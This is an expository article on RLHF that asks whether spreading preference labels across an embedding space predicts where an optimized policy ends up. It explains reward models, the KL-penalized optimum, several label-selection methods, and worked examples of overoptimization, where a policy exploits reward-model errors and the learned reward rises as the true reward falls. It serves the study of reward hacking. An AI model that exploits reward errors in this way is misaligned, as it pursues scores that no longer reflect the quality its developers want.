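# Does diverse labeling in embedding space predict where optimized policies go?

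## Preference labels, reward models and the question of coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward behavior that people can recognize but can't easily specify. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score outputs, and the system then learns to produce outputs that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups of researchers introduced independently in 2011. RLHF became famous through ChatGPT, and developers of language models now use it alongside newer methods, such as rewarding a model for answers in mathematics or code that a program can check.

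Labeling every output would exceed any budget, so someone has to choose which outputs people will compare. A common approach is to choose a widely varied set. A pretrained model converts each candidate output into a list of numbers, with similar outputs getting similar numbers, and the labeling team picks examples from all over the resulting embedding space. But the system being trained changes during training, so an embedding space built beforehand may not show which outputs the system will end up producing, or where it will exploit errors in the scoring.

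### From comparisons to a trained model

The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning starts. For a chatbot, this is usually a language model already trained to follow instructions by imitating written examples.

The reference policy, or a mixture of models, samples two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator gives a preference label by saying which is better. In robotics or games, the annotator compares two short stretches of behavior instead. Comparisons are popular because choosing a response is easier than writing one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that asking users for ideal responses at scale would take too much money and effort, while people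 are often quite good at choosing the better of two.

The labels then train a reward model, which can score any response. People have little further involvement. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues count this division of labor among the method's advantages because the policy can keep improving on behavior that nobody has labeled, but it also creates problems.

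The reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts (Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a more recent family of reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators worked over roughly nine months. Each pair took them between ten seconds and five minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At that price, labeling a few hundred thousand pairs is expensive, and money spent on one kind of response can't be spent on another.

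*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers keep revising both the preference data and the reward models in production, so companies rarely run these steps only once. A single pass is still the place to start, because the question is simplest when the labels are collected before the policy changes.

### What the labels teach and what the policy maximizes

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another:

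$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The function $r$ gives each response a numerical reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a response wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks each response half the time. If the gap is 1, the judge picks the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and if the gap is 3, about 95%.

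It helps to keep two rewards apart. The true reward, $r^*$, is the quality that developers actually care about. The learned reward, $\hat r$, is the score that comes out of the reward model. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $\hat r$ until the formula gives high probability to the choices that annotators made. For each label, training tries to lower the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

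where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model gave the annotator's choice a 95% chance, this comes to about 0.05. If it gave that choice a 5% chance, it comes to about 3, and the reward model's parameters get a much harder push.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The labels also directly constrain the learned reward only on the responses that people compared, and the reward for any other response is an extrapolation.

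Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of training prompts, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ for the probabilities that the policy gives to all possible responses to $x$. The left-hand term is the average learned reward of the policy's responses. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures that movement as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. Each time the policy writes a response that is ten times as likely as under the reference policy, that response contributes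 $\log 10$, about 2.3, to the average. The number $\beta$ scales the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to increase the learned reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how reward errors grow. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one response by 0.3, that response becomes $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely relative to the other responses as it would be with an accurate score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also warns that when the penalty is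 weak, policy optimization can magnify errors that look minor during reward model training.

### A map that exists before the first label

An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained model assigns to a text, an image or a state of a game, so that similar items lie close together. For text, the embedding is usually the language model's internal state after it processes the last word.

Reward models already work on such numbers. Lambert describes the default design as a language model with one small linear layer added to turn its final internal state into a score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses an especially simple version. It keeps Google's Gemma 2 frozen, so training doesn't change that model's parameters. Gemma 2 turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a vector $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, $\hat r(x,y)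 = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. The labels are used only to learn the weights $w$.

The distance between two embeddings is typically the straight-line distance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two paraphrases of the same advice should be close together, and a recipe should be far from a legal disclaimer. A language model learns which texts are similar during pretraining, mostly by predicting text, and it can learn this without any data on which answers people consider good or bad.

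With a linear reward, responses with nearby embeddings must get similar scores, because the gap between two scores can't exceed the length of $w$ times the distance between the embeddings. The true reward need not behave this way. One label is informative about a whole neighborhood if the true reward changes gradually across the space, but not if two nearly identical responses can differ enormously in quality. Much of the case for coverage assumes gradual change, though people who plan labels in embedding space don't always say so.

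Labeling coverage is how fully the labeled examples spread over the space. One common measure is the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest labeled example:

$$\max_{u\in U}\;\min_{\ell\in L}\;\lVert \phi(u)-\phi(\ell)\rVert$$

where $U$ is the pool of candidates and $L$ the set of labeled ones. A small value means that no candidate sits far from a label. Note that the measure only counts candidates in the pool, and the pool has to come from models that already exist.

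A preference label compares two responses, so a pair from a sparsely labeled part of the space can still add almost no information if one response is obviously much worse. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore argue that a comparison set should both explore the space and compare responses whose rewards differ by a moderate amount. Coverage in the sense above concerns only exploration.

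Diverse labeling in embedding space is attractive for planning because the embedding exists before any label or training run. A team can embed its candidates, run a selection algorithm over them and send annotators the whole batch at once. By contrast, a team needs a reward model before it can pick the pairs that model is least certain about. On-policy labels, which are labels on responses from the current or a very recent policy, require a policy that is already being trained. Lambert reports a general assumption in the field that on-policy labels are the best kind, but concedes that the need for them is not well documented.

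### Why unlabeled responses matter more under optimization

Predictive models are built to handle inputs that were not in their training data. A program that reads X-rays, for example, will misread a few, and its makers can estimate how many by testing it on X-rays they held back from training. The program's errors don't affect which patients come in, so the estimate stays good as long as the same sort of patients keep coming.

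Optimization tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a hundred responses have exactly equal true quality. The reward model overrates some and underrates others, but its average error is zero, so it looks unbiased on a held-out test. The response with the highest score is then the most overrated of the hundred. Training the policy repeats this kind of selection, and each round changes the responses available for the next. An average error near zero on the old responses is therefore weak evidence about the error on the ones selected.

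Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use "reward shift" to mean the mismatch that arises because the reward model learns from responses by earlier policies but is then applied to responses by the current one. They write the error on a single response as $\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$, and describe a feedback loop in which the policy drifts toward responses on which the reward model is less reliable and optimization then amplifies the errors. In machine learning, a request to score something unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution query, and RLHF routinely produces such queries.

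Imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's recorded actions, has a milder version of the problem. One mistake puts the system in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. In the classic bounds that Sun and van der Schaar cite, if the system errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's situations, the best guarantee on its total mistakes over $T$ steps grows like $T^2\varepsilon$. If the expert also labels the situations the system reaches, the guarantee improves to $T\varepsilon$. The problem is milder than in RLHF because an imitator reaches unfamiliar situations by accident, while an RLHF policy is optimized toward high scores, some of which are high only because the reward model is wrong.

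If this goes on long enough, it leads to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the true reward has stopped rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores higher on new prompts too, but the higher scores no longer reflect better quality.

### Location, error and exploitation

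The hope behind diverse labeling rests on several claims that need separate tests. The first is that if labels are spread across the embedding space, the policy will stay near some of them. The second is that the reward model is accurate near a label. The third is that any failures will occur in gaps between labels, which more labels can fill.

The location prediction is that the optimized policy's responses fall in regions that the labels cover. One can test this by embedding the trained policy's responses and measuring how far each lies from its nearest label. The prediction holds if nearly all are about as close to a label as the original candidates were.

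The error prediction is that the difference between learned and true reward grows with distance from the labels. It concerns the reward model, not where the policy goes. Testing it requires an independent source of true reward and a common scale, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change any preference.

An exploited response has a high learned reward but a low true reward, and training has made it more common. The prediction is that the policy moves into the gaps between labels and that exploited responses gather there. This could be true even if most responses stay close to labels. For example, 95 responses in 100 might stay close, while the five that stray are the ones with inflated scores.

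A made-up example shows how easily the three can differ. A shop's assistant answers the question "How do I get a refund?" The labels cover only plain step-by-step replies. There are three possible replies, and the KL penalty is weak enough that training selects the one with the highest learned reward. Each cell gives the learned reward, then the true one.

| Reply | Distance from labels | Only location holds | Only error holds | Only exploitation holds |
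|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps, correct deadline | near | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 4 / 7 |
| Plain steps, wrong deadline | near | 8 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 2 |
| Story about an imaginary customer | far | 5 / 5 | 7 / 9 | 6 / 3 |

In the column where only location holds, the policy settles on plain steps with the wrong deadline, which lie among the labels. The reward model is perfectly accurate about the faraway story but badly wrong about a reply that differs from a good one by a single number. Spreading the labels wider would not have helped here, but comparing two plain replies with different deadlines might have.

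Where only the error prediction holds, the reward model is exact near the labels and scores the story two points too low. The policy goes to the story anyway, so the location prediction fails. But the policy is not exploiting the reward model, because the story is better than its score. A large error in a gap does harm only if it makes a bad response look good.

In the last column, the reward model is off by three points on every reply, regardless of its distance from the labels. The policy still leaves the labeled region and produces a story worth 3, even though a reply worth 7 was available close to the labels. Diverse labeling should prevent this kind of failure, since a few comparisons involving such stories could have lowered the inflated score before training began.

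## How labels are chosen to cover an embedding space

A team can use a selection rule to find the gaps it wants to label before training starts. The common rules all take a pool of candidates, a vector for each candidate and a labeling budget, and return a list of items for annotators. They differ in how they measure the unlabeled part of the space, but what the vectors describe and which model computes them matter even more for predicting where a policy will go.

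Annotators work in parallel, so the team has to pick hundreds of comparisons before it sees any answers. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, teach robots by asking people to compare two movements. They explain that a batch of questions must be diverse because the most informative question usually has many near-copies, so choosing only for informativeness yields nearly the same answer many times.

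### Greedy k-center selection

The best-known rule comes from image classification. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed choosing the images to label so that the largest gap between a candidate and its nearest label, the coverage measure from the previous section, is as small as possible. This is the k-center problem. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best set in a large pool, so most people use a greedy shortcut:

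1. Start with the items that already have labels, or with any one item if there are none.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute the distance to its nearest chosen item.
3. Add the candidate with the largest such distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose there are four candidates on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and money for two labels. Starting at 0, the greedy rule adds 10, the farthest point. The largest remaining gap is 2, the distance from the candidate at 2 to the label at 0. If the team had labeled two of the three clustered points instead, the candidate at 10 would be at least 8 away from any label. The best choice is 1 and 10, which leaves a gap of only 1. Starting at 0 rules out that choice, but the greedy rule's gap is never more than twice the smallest possible one, and this example reaches that limit.

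Sener and Savarese also ran a slower solver that improves on the greedy answer and may leave up to one image in 10,000 uncovered. For a batch of 5,000 images, the greedy step took 2 seconds and the solver took about four minutes, for a small gain in accuracy. They measured distances in the last layer of the classifier, which they retrained from scratch after every batch, so the distances changed as labels came in. Running k-center on a frozen pretrained embedding uses the same algorithm, but the distances stay fixed.

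They justify the rule with an upper bound on the classifier's average loss over the whole pool. If the classifier makes no errors on its labeled images, and both its loss and the true label probabilities change gradually across the space, then this average is at most a constant times the largest gap, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. But a valid bound may still be a poor guide to which of two selections is better. Equilbey (2026) checked this in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* on three small pools, with 28 to 148 labels. The largest gap did not consistently rank the selections by how closely the classifier's loss on the labeled examples matched its loss on the pool.

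One reason is that k-center uses labels on isolated points. On 2,000 images of handwritten digits, it left the average image farther from a label than random selection did. The line example shows how this happens if a thousand candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the single one stays at 10. With two labels, k-center still labels the candidate at 10, and the average distance to a label is at least about 0.5. Labels at 0.5 and 1.5 would cut the average to about 0.26 but leave one candidate 8.5 units from the nearest label. Equilbey found that a greedy rule for minimizing the average distance beat random selection on both image pools, under every distance in the study. Sener and Savarese had reported the opposite about a similar clustering rule, which they thought missed the tails of the data. They used deep networks and far more labels, so the better rule may depend on the number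 of labels.

The choice of distance also mattered. When Equilbey measured distance on the digit images without labels, for instance by comparing raw pixels, k-center produced a less accurate classifier than random selection. With distances from a network retrained after each batch, it produced a more accurate one. A language model's embedding is much richer than raw pixels, but it also contains no information from preference labels. A realistic labeling budget also falls far short of full coverage. Greedy k-center had to label 88 to 93% of the 2,000 digit images before its largest gap fell below the smallest distance between images of two different digits. Until then, the gap alone doesn't guarantee that an image's nearest labeled neighbor shows the same digit.

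Each preference label compares two responses, so applying k-center to preferences requires deciding what counts as a point. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, treats each pair of behavior segments as one point. One of its schemes runs greedy k-center on a random batch of pairs, and two others first keep the pairs whose predicted preference is most uncertain, then run k-center on those. Biyik and colleagues represent a pair by the difference between its two feature vectors. With a linear reward, the preference depends only on this difference. Two recipes that differ only in politeness may then map to the same point as two legal answers that differ only in politeness, even though the recipes are far from the legal answers in the embedding space.

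### Entropy estimated from nearest neighbors

A single faraway candidate can determine the largest gap, whereas entropy, which measures how spread out a whole distribution is, depends on all the labeled points. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) introduced BAL-PM, a method based on entropy. Earlier researchers had labeled the comparisons for which a reward model's predictions were least certain and found no benefit over random choice. Melo and colleagues traced the failure to repetition, since a batch chosen by uncertainty alone sometimes contained the same Reddit post more than ten times.

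BAL-PM runs every prompt, alone and with each of its responses, through a frozen base language model once and saves the last layer's internal state for each as a vector. It then trains a group of small networks on the existing labels to predict which response wins from these vectors. If one network gives the first response a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, their disagreement suggests that a label would be informative. If all of them predict 50%, the pair may be a close call, and it scores zero for disagreement.

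To this uncertainty BAL-PM adds a score for the prompt:

$$e(x) = \log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its 13th-nearest neighbor among all prompts, labeled or not, so it is large where prompts are sparse. $n(x)$ is the number of labeled prompts within that neighborhood. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. In theory, $d$ is the dimension of the space, but a value of 1 worked well in practice.

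A prompt in a sparse region, with $D = 2$ and no labeled neighbors, scores $0.69 + 0.58 = 1.27$. A prompt in a dense region, with $D = 0.2$ and four labeled neighbors, scores $-1.61 - 1.51 = -3.12$. BAL-PM multiplies this score by a small weight, 0.01 in the experiments, adds it to the uncertainty and picks the pair with the highest total. If that pair has the sparse-region prompt, the prompt's count of labeled neighbors rises to one, and another pair with the same prompt scores only 0.27. These updates need no new labels, so the procedure can fill a batch of 320 pairs before anyone labels them.

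The experiments used summary comparisons that people had already judged, so requesting a label meant revealing a stored answer. The pool held about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of roughly 14,000 distinct Reddit posts. Melo and colleagues tested the resulting preference models on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons, and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to measure how well the models generalized to a different kind of text. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality on Reddit and 68% fewer on news. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the full dataset. The reduction on Reddit stayed at 31 to 33% when the frozen base model grew from 7 billion parameters to 70 and 140 billion. Removing either the entropy term or the uncertainty term made the results worse.

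All these figures measure preference prediction, as the average log-likelihood the model gave to people's actual choices on held-out pairs. Melo and colleagues did not train a language policy on any of the resulting reward models, which they list as future work. They ran a toy simulation in which prompts and responses were numbers between 0 and 1, and a simple optimizer drew several responses from a base policy and kept the one with the highest learned reward. Better preference prediction was associated with better chosen responses, but the reward models differed only in how much data they had, so the simulation did not test diverse selection. By design, it also left out most of the difficulties caused by a shift in the distribution of responses. BAL-PM is therefore good evidence that diversity reduces the number of labels needed to predict preferences between existing summaries, but it provides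 almost no evidence about an optimized policy.

The entropy term also covers only prompts. The three replies in the earlier shop assistant example all answer the same question, so they share one prompt vector and get the same entropy score. Responses affect selection only through the uncertainty term, and only if they are already in the pool. Another weakness, which Melo and colleagues mention, is that nonsensical prompts may be scattered widely across the embedding space and so get high diversity scores.

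### Covariance selection with the policy's own gradients

A third family of rules keeps track of directions in the space. Each candidate pair has a vector $g$, and the rule adds up a matrix $V$ from the vectors of the pairs chosen so far. The score of a new pair is

$$\lVert g\rVert_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_i\, g_i^\top$$

where $\lambda I$ is a small starting value that makes the matrix invertible. This is a Mahalanobis norm: it measures the length of $g$ but discounts directions in which the chosen vectors already extend far.

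Suppose $V$ is a 2×2 matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because most labels so far lie along the first axis. A pair with vector $(1, 0)$ scores $\sqrt{1/10}$, or about 0.32, while a pair with vector $(0, 1)$ scores 1. After the team chooses the second pair, the second diagonal entry rises to 2, and another pair like it scores 0.71. A pair at $(3, 0)$ could be far from every labeled pair, so k-center might choose it, but it scores 0.95, slightly less than the first pair at $(0, 1)$.

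*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the model in training. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the optimal policy shows that a policy implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. The vector for a pair is the gradient of the gap between the two implied rewards, which lists how much each parameter affects that gap. Training on two pairs with similar gradients would push the parameters in much the same direction, even if the texts look unrelated.

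In each round of the experiments, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs. Lin and colleagues computed gradients for a small set of added parameters and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scaled each one to length one, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. They then picked 50 pairs, one at a time, updating $V$ after each. A reward model trained on human preferences labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. After training on the new labels, the policy generated fresh responses, and the method recomputed the gradients of the pairs labeled earlier. ActiveDPO therefore covers pairs of responses in a space that changes with the policy. The selection rule is motivated by a bound on the error in the estimated reward gap.

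Lin and colleagues also tested whether one selection of preference data can suit every model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on two different parts of a dataset, then trained each version separately on the same three sets of preference data. One set gave one version its best win rate and the other version its worst. A selection rule that uses only a fixed, external embedding would choose the same data for both. The experiment is small and covers only one model, but it is direct evidence that useful coverage depends on the policy being trained as well as the data pool.

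The newest rule in this family, from November 2026, handles several objectives at once. People may judge the same two responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and each judgment costs a label. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, therefore choose a pair and an objective together. Their method, OGC-DPO, keeps a separate matrix $V_k$ for each objective $k$ and multiplies the novelty of the pair's direction by how much a label is likely to change the policy:

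$$\text{score}(z,k) = |q(z) - p_k(z)|\;\lVert \phi(z)\rVert_{V_k^{-1}}$$

Here $z$ is the pair and $\phi(z)$ is its compressed gradient, again from the policy in training. The term $q$ is the policy's implied chance that the first response wins, and $p_k$ is the chance given by a small estimator trained on the labels for that objective. If $q$ is 0.6 and the estimators give 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, the first factor is 0.3 for a helpfulness label and zero for a harmlessness label. The harmlessness label then scores zero, however unexplored the direction. One drawback is that the score is also zero when $q$ and $p_k$ are both 0.5 because neither model has learned anything about the pair. Vu and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the first round of labels at random.

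The policy again generated new responses in each of six rounds, and reward models acting as annotators provided 300 labels per round. The objectives disagreed on 29 to 80% of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected, depending on the dataset and the round. Excluding such pairs lowered the trained policy's average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Unlike ActiveDPO, OGC-DPO does not recompute the gradients of old pairs after selecting them, so its matrices mix directions from several versions of the policy.

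Vu and colleagues prove that, within a round, the greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in their measure of coverage. They describe the measure as "a selection criterion, not a guarantee on the policy's generalization."

### Clustering the responses to one prompt

The rules so far work across many prompts, but *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) starts from many responses to a single prompt. In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model scored them. AMPO converts the responses to vectors and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each response to its nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of the responses assigned to it. It then trains the policy to prefer the response with the highest score overall to the lowest-scoring response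 in each cluster.

If the shop's assistant gives twenty plain answers about refunds, eight stories and four refusals, the three lowest-scoring responses might all be refusals. Training against those three would do little to discourage a bad story. If three clusters match the three kinds of response, AMPO picks the worst plain answer, the worst story and the worst refusal.

A second version replaces the clusters with a cost to minimize,

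$$\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i}\,\min_{j\in S}\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar r$ the average score, $e_i$ the response's vector and $S$ the set of responses to train against. Responses with low scores count for more, so they should end up close to a member of $S$. Gupta and colleagues justify this by assuming that lowering the probability of one response also limits the probability of its neighbors. The vectors can come from any text encoder, and Gupta and colleagues don't say which one they used. But nothing forces a policy to treat two responses alike just because a separate encoder places them close together.

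AMPO covers responses, but it reduces the number of training examples, not the number of preference labels, since the reward model has to score every response before the selection begins. The reward model's errors also affect AMPO. The highest of the 32 scores is especially likely to be an overestimate, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a hundred equally good responses, and AMPO trains the policy toward the response with that score.

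### Selecting labels for a policy that does not exist yet

| Method | What it spreads out | Source of the vectors | Source of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-center, original form | Images | Classifier in training | Fixed collection |
| BAL-PM | Prompts | Frozen base model | Stored summaries |
| ActiveDPO | Pairs of responses | Policy in training | Current policy, every round |
| OGC-DPO | Pairs of responses, per objective | Policy in training | Current policy, every round |
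| AMPO | Responses to one prompt | Unnamed text encoder | Starting policy, 32 per prompt |

Coverage in a frozen space depends only on the positions of the candidates and the labeled items. Suppose two companies use k-center on the same pool and buy labels for the same pairs, but one company's annotators prefer short replies and the other's prefer long ones. Their coverage is the same, yet their policies will move in opposite directions. Coverage of this kind therefore can't predict by itself which way a policy will move. It's more like a way to protect against movement in any direction the pool includes. BAL-PM's uncertainty term does depend on the annotators' answers, but it measures where the reward model is unsure, which may not be where the reward is high.

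The largest gap also depends on which candidates are in the pool. In the line example, with labels at 0 and 10, it was 2. If the trained policy produces responses at 25, they are 15 units from the nearest label, but the team's figure is still 2 because the pool had no candidate there. As Equilbey points out, adding candidates can never reduce the largest gap for a given set of labels. The gap measured before training is therefore a lower bound on the gap after the policy's new responses join the pool. Prompt coverage is less exposed to this problem because developers usually choose the training prompts in advance, but what the policy will write in reply is still unknown.

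ActiveDPO and OGC-DPO use much better information, since their candidates and vectors both come from the current policy. This information still predates the policy's next update, which may be good enough when a batch of 50 or 300 labels comes before each short round of training. If labeling stops and a long run of reinforcement learning follows, the last selection soon no longer describes the current policy.

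Even a large sample from the reference policy can miss a response that becomes common after optimization. If the reference policy produces a response once in a million attempts, a pool of 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Whether optimization makes that response common depends on its score from the reward model, which the team can't train until the annotators have finished.

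## How optimization moves a policy away from the labeled responses

Labeling teams often draw their candidates from the reference policy, and reinforcement learning then changes how often each kind of response appears. The first section gave a formula for the policy that best trades off the learned reward against the KL penalty. Deriving it shows how a response almost absent from the candidates can make up most of the trained policy's output.

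### Why a rare response can take over

For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The formula from the first section is then

$$\pi_{\hat r}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_{\hat r}(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. After substituting that into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and what remains is

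$$\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r}\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_{\hat r}$.

Because the reward is in an exponent, a response that is a tenth as likely as another under the reference policy needs a score only $\beta\log 10$ higher, about $2.3\beta$, to become equally likely after optimization. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference policy writes some response once in a million attempts, a score 1.4 points above all the others makes that response about as common as all of them put together. A response that starts with half the probability can at most double its share, however much the reward model overrates it.

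Suppose a reference policy gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, better answers 9.9% of the time and flawed answers 0.1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the first two types correctly but gives flawed answers a 6. At $\beta = 1$, the three weights are 0.900, $0.099\times e\approx 0.269$ and $0.001\times e^6\approx 0.403$, so flawed answers make up about 26% of the optimized policy. At $\beta = 0.5$, their weight is $0.001\times e^{12}\approx 163$, against 1.6 for the other two types combined, so they make up about 99%.

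| Policy | Ordinary | Better | Flawed | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 83.1% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 57.2% | 17.1% | 25.7% | 1.71 | −0.34 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99.0% | 5.94 | −1.98 |

Gentle optimization improves the policy slightly, but stronger optimization makes it much worse even as the learned reward keeps rising. All of the damage comes from one error on a thousandth of the responses. If flawed answers had the correct score of −2, the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would give better answers about 45% of the time. A test on typical responses would barely detect the error, because its average under the reference policy is only 0.008.

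Diverse labeling helps catch rare, unusual-looking flawed answers if they have been sampled. If one reference response in 1,000 is flawed, a random sample of 1,000 contains no flawed answer with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%, and then no selection rule can choose one. If the sample does contain one and its embedding is far from the rest, greedy k-center will pick it early, whereas a random choice of 50 responses would include it only 5% of the time.

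### Which errors attract a policy during training

Real training doesn't jump straight to the optimum. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which responses gain probability along the way. They analyzed a simplified policy with one prompt, a feature vector for each response and no KL penalty. If the feature vectors are perpendicular and of length one, the unnormalized log-probability of a response grows at the rate

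$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's average learned reward. The factor $\pi(y)$ slows down rare responses. At the start of the three-type example, better answers grow at a rate of $0.099\times 0.895\approx 0.089$, and flawed answers at $0.001\times 5.895\approx 0.006$. The better type therefore grows 15 times as fast at first, even though the optimum at $\beta=0.5$ consists almost entirely of flawed answers.

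Shang and colleagues prove more generally that if the learned and true rewards differ only on responses that are very improbable at the start, a policy trained on the learned reward stays close to one trained on the true reward for a given length of training. The guarantee requires the starting probability of those responses to be exponentially smaller as training gets longer, so it is reassuring for short runs but doesn't justify ignoring rare errors in a long run.

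A wrong score is also mostly harmless if it is below the policy's average score at the start, because the response then tends to lose probability anyway. But if an excellent response gets a score that low, the policy may never learn to produce it. Scores that are too high cause the familiar problem when a bad response outscores the best one. A bad response with a middling score can also do damage if it is common at the start, because the policy concentrates probability on it and takes a very long time to move away.

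Some reward errors even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, a policy trained on the correct rewards got stuck on it. Giving the mediocre response a score of −1 sent the policy directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints. When the model got partial credit for each constraint, it could end up learning only the easier one.

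When two responses have overlapping feature vectors, raising the probability of one also raises the other's. A rare flawed response can therefore become more likely because it shares features with a common, well-scored one. These features are the policy's own, so this effect supports using the gradient-based distances in ActiveDPO and OGC-DPO more than distances in a frozen embedding.

The theory explains only part of what happens in practice. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They then adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless under the theory. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but its correlation with the actual gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to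 improbable responses did not consistently help.

### How true reward rises and falls

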